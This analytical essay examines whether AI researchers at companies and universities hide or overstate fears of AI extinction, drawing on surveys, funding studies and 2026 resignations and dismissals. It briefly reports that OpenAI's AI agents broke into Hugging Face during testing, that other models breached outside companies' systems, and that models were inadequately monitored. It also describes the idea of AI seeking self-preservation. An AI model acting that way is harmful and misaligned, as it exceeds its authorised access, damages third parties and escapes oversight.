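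A sample of 25 is enough to show that some researchers have had these experiences and to suggest why, but not to show how common they are. Even if the seven company scientists had been chosen at random, their unanimous answers would be compatible with a true share as low as about 60%. They were far from random, since the team sought researchers who had written or thought about the subject, and 157 of the people invited did not take part. One researcher sorted the answers into themes, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted them differently.

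Career stage also complicates the comparison, because five of the nine academics were PhD students, while all the company participants were research scientists. Some of the apparent difference between universities and companies may therefore be a difference between students and established scientists. The company staff were also describing conversations with colleagues, and people who discuss an intelligence explosion freely at work may still need permission to discuss it with a journalist.

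### The old stigma

The PhD student's fear of looking like a crackpot has a long history. In 2009 a panel convened by the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, considered whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. It reported overall scepticism about both an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The scepticism may have been sincere, but a junior researcher who disagreed would have known that the field's leaders were sceptical.

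Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected insults that critics had used for concern about AI risk, including "Terminator-like fantasies", "technopanic" and "luddite". He also reported that senior researchers had contacted people writing about deliberately malicious AI because they worried about how publication might affect funding for AI research. Tenure would not remove this motive for silence, since tenured professors also need grants.

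This kind of stigma would tend to hide worry. On nine of the ten taboo conclusions, the psychologists who believed the conclusion were more reluctant to discuss it than those who rejected it. If AI researchers behaved the same way, those who were worried about risk would have spoken less readily than their colleagues while worry was disreputable, and researchers would have seemed less worried overall than they were.

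Researchers who doubt the risk can also face stigma. Yampolskiy, who thinks the danger is grave, called some of his opponents "AI Risk Deniers" and compared them to climate change deniers.

The stigma has probably weakened. Four assistant professors were among the scientists listed near the top of the 2023 extinction statement, so some people without tenure were willing to be associated with the idea. Field and colleagues noted that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, was hosting a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026. Publishing on a subject that has its own workshop can help a young researcher's career, although a technical paper on self-improving systems is still safer than a newspaper article about human extinction.

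### Company money, computing and joint posts

Many professors have received money from AI companies, though they don't work for them. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. When they also counted past jobs, internships and support during graduate study, the share with some financial tie rose to 84%. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, it was 97% (32 of 33).

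The study could not determine whether another 118 professors had received company grants, so the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. It covered four elite universities, which probably attract more company money than most. It also counted ties from any point in a career, so it included professors whose only tie was a student internship twenty years ago.

Company funding looks much less important when counted by paper than by professor. Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% acknowledged industry funding and 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding. These are minimum figures because researchers don't always name their funders. They are compatible with the higher figures for professors, because one company grant in a long career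 creates a tie but may pay for only a few papers.

These numbers do not show that company money changes what professors say about risk. Abdalla and Abdalla argued that funding can influence researchers whether or not the companies intend it to, because researchers who need money will adapt their proposals to what they think a funder wants. They compared this with the tobacco industry, which for decades paid for research that drew attention away from the dangers of smoking, though they acknowledged that the analogy was imperfect. Courts forced the tobacco companies to release internal documents that revealed their motives, but no comparable record exists for AI.

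Industry funding may also have benefits. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023) cites research in which academics with industry funding published more and said the funding let them study newer and more interesting questions. However, companies may choose to fund academics who were already productive.

Computing power may create a stronger dependence than grants. Most academics lack the hardware and data to train large models, and *Big Tech Companies Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology* (2022) argues that this lets companies influence which research is possible. Critics are affected most, because testing whether a company's model is dangerous often requires access that only the company can give, and researchers may hesitate to publish anything that would end it. This could discourage professors from criticizing a particular product while leaving them free to warn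 about AI in general.

Joint appointments further weaken the protection of a university post. Hinton, for example, held a post at the University of Toronto but did not feel free to speak while Google was also paying him. At the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, the faculty has included a vice-president of Google and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia, and about a third of the institute's money came from industry. Abdalla and Abdalla observed that the institute had been largely quiet about ethical problems its funders caused, but accepted that the funding was not necessarily the reason.

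### Researchers paid by safety philanthropies

Some researchers who have neither tenure nor a company employer work in non-profit institutes, or in university groups funded by grants from foundations and wealthy donors who want to reduce the risks from AI. They can criticise Google or OpenAI without endangering their salaries, and say outright that the companies should stop.

Researchers who depend on AI safety donors are less free to disagree with their funders. A computer scientist who loses one public grant can apply for another on a different subject, but a researcher whose whole career is in AI safety may have only a few possible donors, who know each other and read the same work. Saying that the danger is small could remove the reason for her own job, while saying that only a complete ban would help could alarm a donor who values good relations with the companies. Safety funding can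 therefore make either opinion risky to express, whether or not it rewards alarm overall.

Abdalla and Abdalla's argument about company grants also applies to foundation grants. A foundation can influence what researchers say without asking anyone to exaggerate, because applicants will notice if it prefers proposals that share its view of the problem. Funding can also affect how readers judge research. For example, a safety training programme funded the interview study of how worried AI researchers are, so a sceptical reader may discount the results even if the funder had no influence on them. Google has made the same kind of objection, questioning a watchdog group's work because the group had received money from Oracle, one of Google's rivals.

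Long-term public funding can reduce dependence on private donors. The money Canada and Germany have promised should do this for LawZero, Bengio's institute. But governments rarely offer so much to researchers who are not already famous, so a young researcher who shares Bengio's fears will usually still have to choose between a university, a company and a small group of donors.

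## Resignations, dismissals and staff who speak while employed

A single well-documented case can prove that some researchers face a pressure, but not how many. Three cases from the autumn of 2026 are unusually well documented. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks supported parts of his account while still working at Anthropic. Three weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, for reasons that are still disputed.

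### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. On 8 September he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He said OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as responsible.

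He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. His finances make that denial more credible. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Anthropic's employees had to stay six months before any of their shares vested, and Coxon left after four. He told Mills he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He had criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic, although he still owned equity in OpenAI and might have benefited from attacking its competitor.

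Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. His charge of irresponsibility was therefore mainly a judgement about the race, which anyone could make from public facts, rather than a disclosure of misconduct. His inside information was about what his colleagues believed, and they were free to contradict him.

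The posts had over 115 million views within a day. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), put the figure at 169 million by 13 September, 28 times the audience for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. That implies about six million views for Leike, who was far better known in the field. A view means only that X showed someone the post, so view counts are weak evidence of how many people read the posts carefully or believed them.

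Coxon had no tenure, pension or famous prize, so his case shows that a young, little-known researcher can reach an enormous audience. His employer's name probably brought him some of the attention that a Nobel Prize brings Geoffrey Hinton, since the headlines introduced Coxon as an Anthropic researcher. He was also willing to say things that earlier critics had found embarrassing. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, he said that AI development didn't look very different from "Terminator", a comparison that sceptics had long used as an insult.

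Coxon made his widely read attack on OpenAI only when he was leaving the AI industry altogether, months after he had left the company. The timing may reflect career incentives, since a researcher who hopes to work for another frontier company has a reason to be polite about all of them. But Coxon may also have needed to see the second company before he concluded that the problem was the race and not one employer.

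### The response in Congress

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill requiring developers to build in a "kill switch" that a human could activate. Representative Nathaniel Moran, the bill's Republican co-sponsor, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for careful policymaking.

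Earlier warnings by staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had drawn a narrower reaction, as Reuters noted in BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). But not everything that followed was due to Coxon. Senator Ted Cruz said after the resignation that he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Based on what Thune told Reuters in July, work on that bill had begun long before Coxon's posts. AI models had also broken into outside companies' systems that summer, which gave lawmakers another reason to be alarmed.

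The attention did not quickly lead to legislation. Republican leaders in the House gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent, Solender reported, and the House had only four more days in session before the November election. Outside Washington, Coxon was due to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October. The council's speaker had asked him to appear while it considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

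A senior House Democrat who would speak only anonymously said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. With so many colleagues demanding action that week, the lawmaker evidently saw some risk in being named as unworried, and unworried researchers may have felt the same.

### Hubinger and Marks back him from inside

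Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. He replied to Coxon on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. According to Nolan, Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

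Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote his own thread and said he was speaking for himself, not the company. He wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction and that this could happen in the next few years. He said they kept building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that researchers could "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but had no method that reliably aligned them.

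These posts are strong evidence that company scientists can warn of extinction while still employed. Neither man is a founder or chief executive. Hubinger also criticised his own employer's readiness, which contracts and press offices tend to discourage. He replied quickly enough that Stanciuc (2026) reported it the next morning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo, while publishing a plan to keep building.

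Anthropic may be an unusually easy place to say this. It has long presented itself as the company most concerned about safety, and its chief executive was also warning of extinction. Both men lead teams whose work matters more if the danger is real, so their warnings fit their jobs. Their posts cannot show that a researcher at Google or Meta would be as safe saying the same thing, or even that a more junior colleague at Anthropic would feel as safe.

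They also backed only part of Coxon's account. Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years, whereas Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade. Both men confirmed that colleagues feared extinction, but in the remarks that Nolan quoted, neither endorsed Coxon's charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Without knowing their private views, readers can't tell whether they disagreed with the charge, as people who had chosen to stay well might, or thought that endorsing it would go too far for a current employee.

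Marks wrote, "The more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He gave no figures, and a team leader hears mostly from people near his own work. If he is right, senior staff may be more concerned because they know more about unreleased models, or because they joined earlier, when AI companies were small and people who worried about superintelligence were more likely to apply. Junior staff may instead be just as worried but hide it from managers such as Marks.

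His claim is hard to reconcile with the idea that owning shares makes people less worried, because senior employees usually own the most. If he is right, listening to senior staff would also make the public overestimate how worried employees are overall, even if nobody hides anything. Suppose a company has 100 senior researchers, of whom 60% are worried, and 900 junior ones, of whom 30% are. Overall, 33% are worried. If one in ten senior researchers and one in a hundred junior ones speak publicly, whatever their views, the public will hear from 19 people on average, and 46% of them will be worried. The public would get an accurate picture of senior opinion but not of opinion across the company. Senior opinion would deserve more weight if senior staff worry because of what they know about unreleased models, but not if they worry more only because of when they were hired.

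### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three employees after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The company had asked the testing group METR to investigate the break-in independently. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. METR published a detailed report in late August, and the Wall Street Journal revealed the dismissals on 1 October.

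OpenAI said the safety researchers it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust its work depended on. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including a number of violations, but did not disclose what the violations were. The company did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

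The three gave different accounts of their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three also denied leaking to The Information, a news site, concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its latest model.

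At the end of the month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI had acted after checking the researchers' personal phones. The company reportedly found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. The researchers said they had never given confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages don't show whether this is true, because people use them for ordinary privacy as well as to hide wrongdoing, and once deleted, they can't be used as evidence either way.

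Both sides could be telling the truth about much of this. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforces strictly only when it is already unhappy with an employee. It would help to know how the company treats staff outside the safety team who handle information the same way. Casar and nineteen other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on 29 October and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared and with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups.

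OpenAI had already dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said publicly that he had written an internal memo criticising the company's security, and that the supposed leak was a document on preparing for advanced AI that he had shared with outside researchers for comments. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Again, the two sides disagreed about the motive, and the alleged offence involved contact with outsiders, which safety researchers need for their work more than most engineers do.

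The three researchers' most important claim for public debate is that the dismissals made current employees afraid to speak. Wang said the message to staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". The researchers have a grievance, and nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff now say less. But the dismissals could have this effect even if they were justified, because colleagues who don't know exactly what the offence was can protect themselves only by avoiding everything that resembles it. OpenAI's written promise not to retaliate gives them little protection, because it covers reports to outside authorities such as regulators, and METR and Redwood are private organisations.

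By every account, OpenAI objected to how the three handled information. None of them lost their job for giving a newspaper interview about extinction, and they addressed the public only afterwards. The immediate danger is therefore to private communication. Those who wrote the letter feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access. If staff become wary of talking to evaluators, published evaluations will contain less information, and professors and journalists who rely on them will know less.

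### Comparing what people said before and after they left

If a researcher's message changes on leaving a company, the company was probably filtering it; otherwise, the researcher probably believed it all along. Comparing what someone said before and after leaving is most informative when the change comes quickly, before the person has had time to learn much or make new friends.

Jan Leike warned publicly about the risks of AI while he worked at OpenAI, and began to criticise the company publicly after he resigned. He and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. In July 2023 the two wrote on OpenAI's website that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Leike left the following May, hours after Sutskever, with an announcement that read only "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). Three days later he wrote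 that safety at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, October 2024).

OpenAI had thus let Leike warn of extinction while he worked there, but he had kept his opinion of the company from the public. He could hardly have formed that opinion in three days, and he wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time. By the end of the month he had joined Anthropic, a competitor, where criticizing OpenAI carried no penalty for him but criticizing Anthropic might. Researchers who leave one employer for another often face new limits on what they can say in place of the old ones.

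The case of William Saunders, who had worked on the same team, helps separate the effect of leaving from the effect of the exit agreement. In the spring of 2024, after he had signed the agreement, someone on an online forum asked him why he had left, and he answered "no comment". By July, after OpenAI had retreated from enforcing its non-disparagement clauses, he was saying in a podcast interview that its leaders' decisions reminded him more of the Titanic than of the Apollo space programme. He had already left the company when he made both statements, so departure alone does not explain the difference. The agreement is the most likely explanation, though other former staff had also spoken out by July and may have given him courage.

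Yann LeCun, the most useful comparison on the other side of the debate, repeatedly dismissed fears of extinction while he worked at Meta. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." A suspicious listener could attribute his views to his salary, since Meta was spending billions of dollars on AI. At the end of 2025 he left to found AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves.

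Leaving Meta changed what LeCun said about the company. In an interview with the Financial Times in January 2026, he said that its staff had "fudged" the test results of a model called Llama 4 "a little bit". But he gave no sign of having hidden a fear of extinction. He repeated that language models are a dead end on the way to superintelligence, which is the reason for much of his calm. This suggests that he had believed what he said at Meta. However, his new company relies on the same argument, so he still has a commercial reason to make it. It would also be embarrassing for him to adopt a fear he has ridiculed for years.

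LeCun also said in that interview that some people at Meta would probably have liked him to stop calling language models a dead end. If so, he was under pressure to keep quiet about a reason not to fear superintelligence soon, because it reflected badly on Meta's product. A company that wants its technology praised may be as uncomfortable with scientists who think it is weak as with those who think it is dangerous.

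In all three comparisons, the speaker made his view of his employer public after he left, and his view of extinction stayed roughly the same. Hinton is a partial exception, because he gave only a guarded answer about extinction while he worked at Google. Three men, all prominent enough that someone recorded their earlier statements, are too few to establish a rule. Most engineers say nothing in public before they leave, so they have no earlier statements to compare.

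A person who speaks differently after resigning may also have changed their mind before they left. Coxon may have left Anthropic because he had become more worried. In that case, his new belief caused both the resignation and the posts, and Anthropic had not filtered what he said. To tell whether a person's views had changed or their employer had filtered them, an observer would need a dated private record, such as an internal memo or an anonymous survey, from before the person decided to leave.

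### The people these cases leave out

People who leave without a complaint rarely make news. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 because he wanted to concentrate on alignment. Leike had made the same move three months earlier. Schulman said he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to alignment research. People who cite departures as evidence of alarm tend to include Schulman's without mentioning his explanation.

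Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left within months, Fortune reported, but only a few of them publicly criticised the company. The rest may have stayed quiet because they were afraid, bound by contract, tired or happy with a better offer. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) described at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI who left conspicuously in a single week that February. One was Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, whose resignation letter warned that "the world is in peril". Their reasons for leaving varied, so these exits cannot all be counted as warnings of extinction.

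Some staff change roles without leaving the company. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who led OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks, gave up that role weeks before mentioning it in a cheerful LinkedIn post announcing that he had become an intern there. The Next Web reported that OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist". An outsider can read either move as a protest, a demotion or a welcome change of work.

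Suppose that 100 safety researchers leave their companies in a year, 30 of them out of alarm and 70 for other reasons. Six of the alarmed researchers and seven of the others write publicly about leaving. The press covers five of the six warnings and one of the seven friendly farewells. Readers then see six departures, of which 83% express alarm, although the true share is 30%. The coverage exaggerates how typical alarm is among leavers, but it also understates how many are alarmed, because readers see only five of the 30.

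Quiet refusals are even harder to count. Lists of departures don't include a student who turns down a frontier company's offer because she thinks its work is reckless, an engineer who declines to join a project and moves to another team, or a researcher who holds back his resignation letter until his shares vest. Casar's letter mentioned two OpenAI employees who told executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The public learned of that warning only because the break-in happened and the New York Times reported what had preceded it. If the models had stayed inside their test environment, outsiders would have been unable to tell the two employees from colleagues who had no concerns to raise.

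## Surveys and anonymous accounts of what researchers believe

Anonymous surveys reach researchers who never speak publicly about AI risk, and they count a doctoral student's answer the same as Yoshua Bengio's. Employers can't punish respondents, and colleagues can't ridicule them, for answers nobody can trace. This makes such answers the best available check on public statements. If company scientists sound calmer than professors in public but report just as much worry in an anonymous survey, the worried ones are probably holding back. If they also report less worry in the survey, their public calm is probably sincere.

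Anonymous answers can still reflect the effect of pay on sincere belief and a wish to influence the survey's result. Surveys of AI researchers make the news, so respondents who want regulation have a reason to overstate the danger, and those who fear regulation have a reason to play it down. Some company staff may also distrust the promise of confidentiality, especially when answering on a work computer.

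A survey estimates W and U, the numbers of worried and unworried researchers in the formula for the visible balance of opinion, but it does not measure how readily either group speaks publicly.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, conducts the longest-running survey of AI researchers. In the latest wave, in 2024, 1,580 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals gave their expectations about advanced AI. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums these up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

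Support among AI researchers for slowing AI development may have grown since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In AI Impacts' 2023 wave, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. But the questions differ, and a researcher might want frontier companies to slow down while hoping that AI in general advances quickly. The real change in opinion may therefore be smaller than the difference between these figures.

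The 2023 wave is older but more useful here, because AI Impacts published its results by sector. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) looked for the email address of everyone who had published in 2022 at five major conferences or in one journal. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. The researchers offered each participant $50 and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress".

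Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random.

| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
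| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. The median was 5% for both academics and industry scientists.

In a separate question, respondents considered the long-run effect of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among five outcomes. Here the sectors differed slightly. The table gives the median for each outcome, so the columns need not add up to 100%.

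| Long-run outcome for humanity | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| Good on balance | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

Industry scientists were a little more hopeful than academics but no less fearful. If working for a company made people discount the danger, or if companies mainly attracted people who already did, the figure in the last row would probably be lower. The effects of working for a company and of who joins one might still cancel out, for example if worried people joined to make AI safer and then became less worried. But the simplest reading is that beliefs differ little between the sectors, so any large difference in what their scientists say publicly about extinction probably comes from their willingness to speak.

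However, two sectors can have the same median even if one contains many more people who think extinction is likely. A median of 5% means only that about half the group gave 5% or less and about half gave 5% or more. Respondents also favor round numbers, so medians tend to fall on 5% or 10% even when the underlying answers differ.

These results give the public debate a benchmark that depends heavily on who counts as worried. On the question about long-run outcomes, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%, 38% gave at least 10%, and about one in ten gave at least 25%. A panel of two worried researchers and two calm ones would therefore slightly under-represent worry if the threshold is 5%, somewhat over-represent it at 10%, and greatly over-represent it at 25%. People who complain that the press exaggerates researchers' fears and people who complain that it hides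 them may simply be using different thresholds.

Another result may help explain why researchers keep quiet. Of the respondents, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Some were probably thinking of the general public, but a scientist considering a public warning still has reason to expect scepticism from colleagues, even though about half of them would privately put the chance of disaster at 5% or more.

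### Asking what worries researchers most

A larger survey seems at first to contradict AI Impacts' findings. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take part in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

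O'Donovan's team at University College London presents the 3% figure as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. The figure is good evidence against the idea that most AI researchers think mainly about extinction, but it does not show that only 3% believe the risk is serious. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% or 10% may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

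The 3% figure for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (2%) and human disempowerment (1%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, since one answer could fall into up to three categories. At 12%, the group would be about as large as malicious use, the largest single category, though not everyone in the combined group was thinking of catastrophe.

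Among respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. This is also compatible with the AI Impacts results, where 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Many AI researchers have mixed views about risk. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and others, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits and 21% were mainly positive. They also cite the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 1,013 AI experts, who were more optimistic than the American public but, like the public, wanted more regulation. A researcher with mixed views could truthfully give a journalist an alarming quote or a reassuring one, depending on the question.

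O'Donovan and colleagues found a few differences by employer. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which could make them sound more reassuring in interviews even if they are candid. But "the risks of AI" covers everything from deepfakes to extinction, so this result is little evidence of their views on extinction. Researchers in firms also more often named hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry, and hardly any named environmental damage. The team did not report a difference on existential risk.

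Researchers' expectations about the technology may matter more than who employs them. About half the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

### A small survey that separates out safety researchers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and compared academics, industry professionals and AI safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

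| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry professionals were slightly less worried than academics on the first two statements, but they were also less inclined to call safety work a waste of time. None of these gaps means much, because the published averages are consistent with groups of only 14 people in industry and 7 in safety research. A gap of a few tenths of a point can easily arise by chance in groups that small.

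The gap between safety researchers and other researchers is far too wide to dismiss in that way. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so they may not be typical even of their own field. But their answers suggest that a researcher's speciality predicts worry better than whether they work for a university or a company. A journalist who wants an expert on AI risk will naturally call a safety researcher, and so will hear from the most worried part of the field even if nobody has silenced the rest.

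Field also found that many AI experts had never encountered the main arguments about AI risk. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to seek things such as self-preservation whatever their final goals. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such concepts. Perhaps reading the arguments makes people worry, or perhaps only people who are already worried read them. Either way, some researchers say nothing in public about extinction because they have barely considered the question, not because they are hiding an opinion.

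### Who chooses to answer

All these surveys have low response rates, and critics suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 AI Impacts survey may have been biased towards alarm. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which summarizes the survey's results, suspected that many unconcerned researchers had never opened the questionnaire.

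The 58% of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance make up about 9% of everyone the team contacted. The true share among everyone contacted could therefore be anywhere from 9%, if nobody who ignored the invitation shared that view, to 94%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires an argument about why people did not reply.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives several such arguments. The invitation did not mention risk, so researchers had little chance to accept or refuse on that basis. Only about 15% of people who opened the survey left without answering anything, and 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few can have quit because questions about extinction irritated them. In 2022 she also tried different logos on the invitations, including that of MIRI, which is known for its alarm about AI, and the logo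 made no systematic difference to the response rate.

Her best argument is that respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar. Committed activists would not describe themselves that way, so they cannot account for that median. There could still be a subtler bias, since researchers who find speculation about the future silly may delete the email while those who find it mildly interesting take the $50.

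Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave a higher median, 9%. Reflection may make researchers more worried, but worried people also have more reason to reflect. Elsewhere in the paper, Grace and colleagues report a much bigger gap, with 71% of those who had thought a lot giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. That figure is probably a mistake, since another of their tables shows a median of only 5% for the same group and outcomes.

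Company scientists were less willing to take part, which is the main difficulty in comparing sectors. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Those in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as researchers in general, which suggests that about 9% of them did. Well-paid people may not care about the $50 offered, or company scientists may be wary of surveys. Both sectors gave a median of 5%, so giving industry's answers more weight would not change the overall median. But that correction assumes that the company scientists who answered resemble the nine in ten who did not. If fear of an employer kept some worried scientists from answering, the survey would miss the people whose views are most needed.

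Researchers whose work had at least 1,000 citations were also only 69% as likely to respond as the average. Citations and years in the field made no significant difference to when respondents expected human-level machines, but the published results do not break down estimates of the probability of extinction by either measure. They therefore cannot settle whether Samuel Marks is right that senior company staff worry more than junior ones.

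The O'Donovan survey is more exposed to the same objection. It reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the analysed answers came from about 4% of the people invited. O'Donovan's team offered no payment and accepts that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Grace, who runs the competing survey, also objected that the team had excluded a fifth of the completed responses. The team explains that it kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form, which is an ordinary ethical requirement and no sign of manipulation.

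### Who pays, and how the questions are worded

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also funded a lot of AI safety research, funded the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please a particular funder. She adds that much of the money, about $100,000, went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. This is a fair answer to the charge of rigging, but it does not address the milder point that funders influence which questions researchers ask. A foundation that worries about extinction is more likely to pay for a survey about it, and the headline will then be about extinction whatever figure the survey reports.

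O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the field of AI safety has prioritised speculative dangers over more immediate and unequal ones, and they criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as experts who can forecast the future. Their own survey used an open question that did not prompt respondents to think about extinction, and few mentioned it. AI Impacts asked about extinction directly, and nearly everyone gave a probability. Each team's best-known result fits its outlook, but both results can be true of the same researchers.

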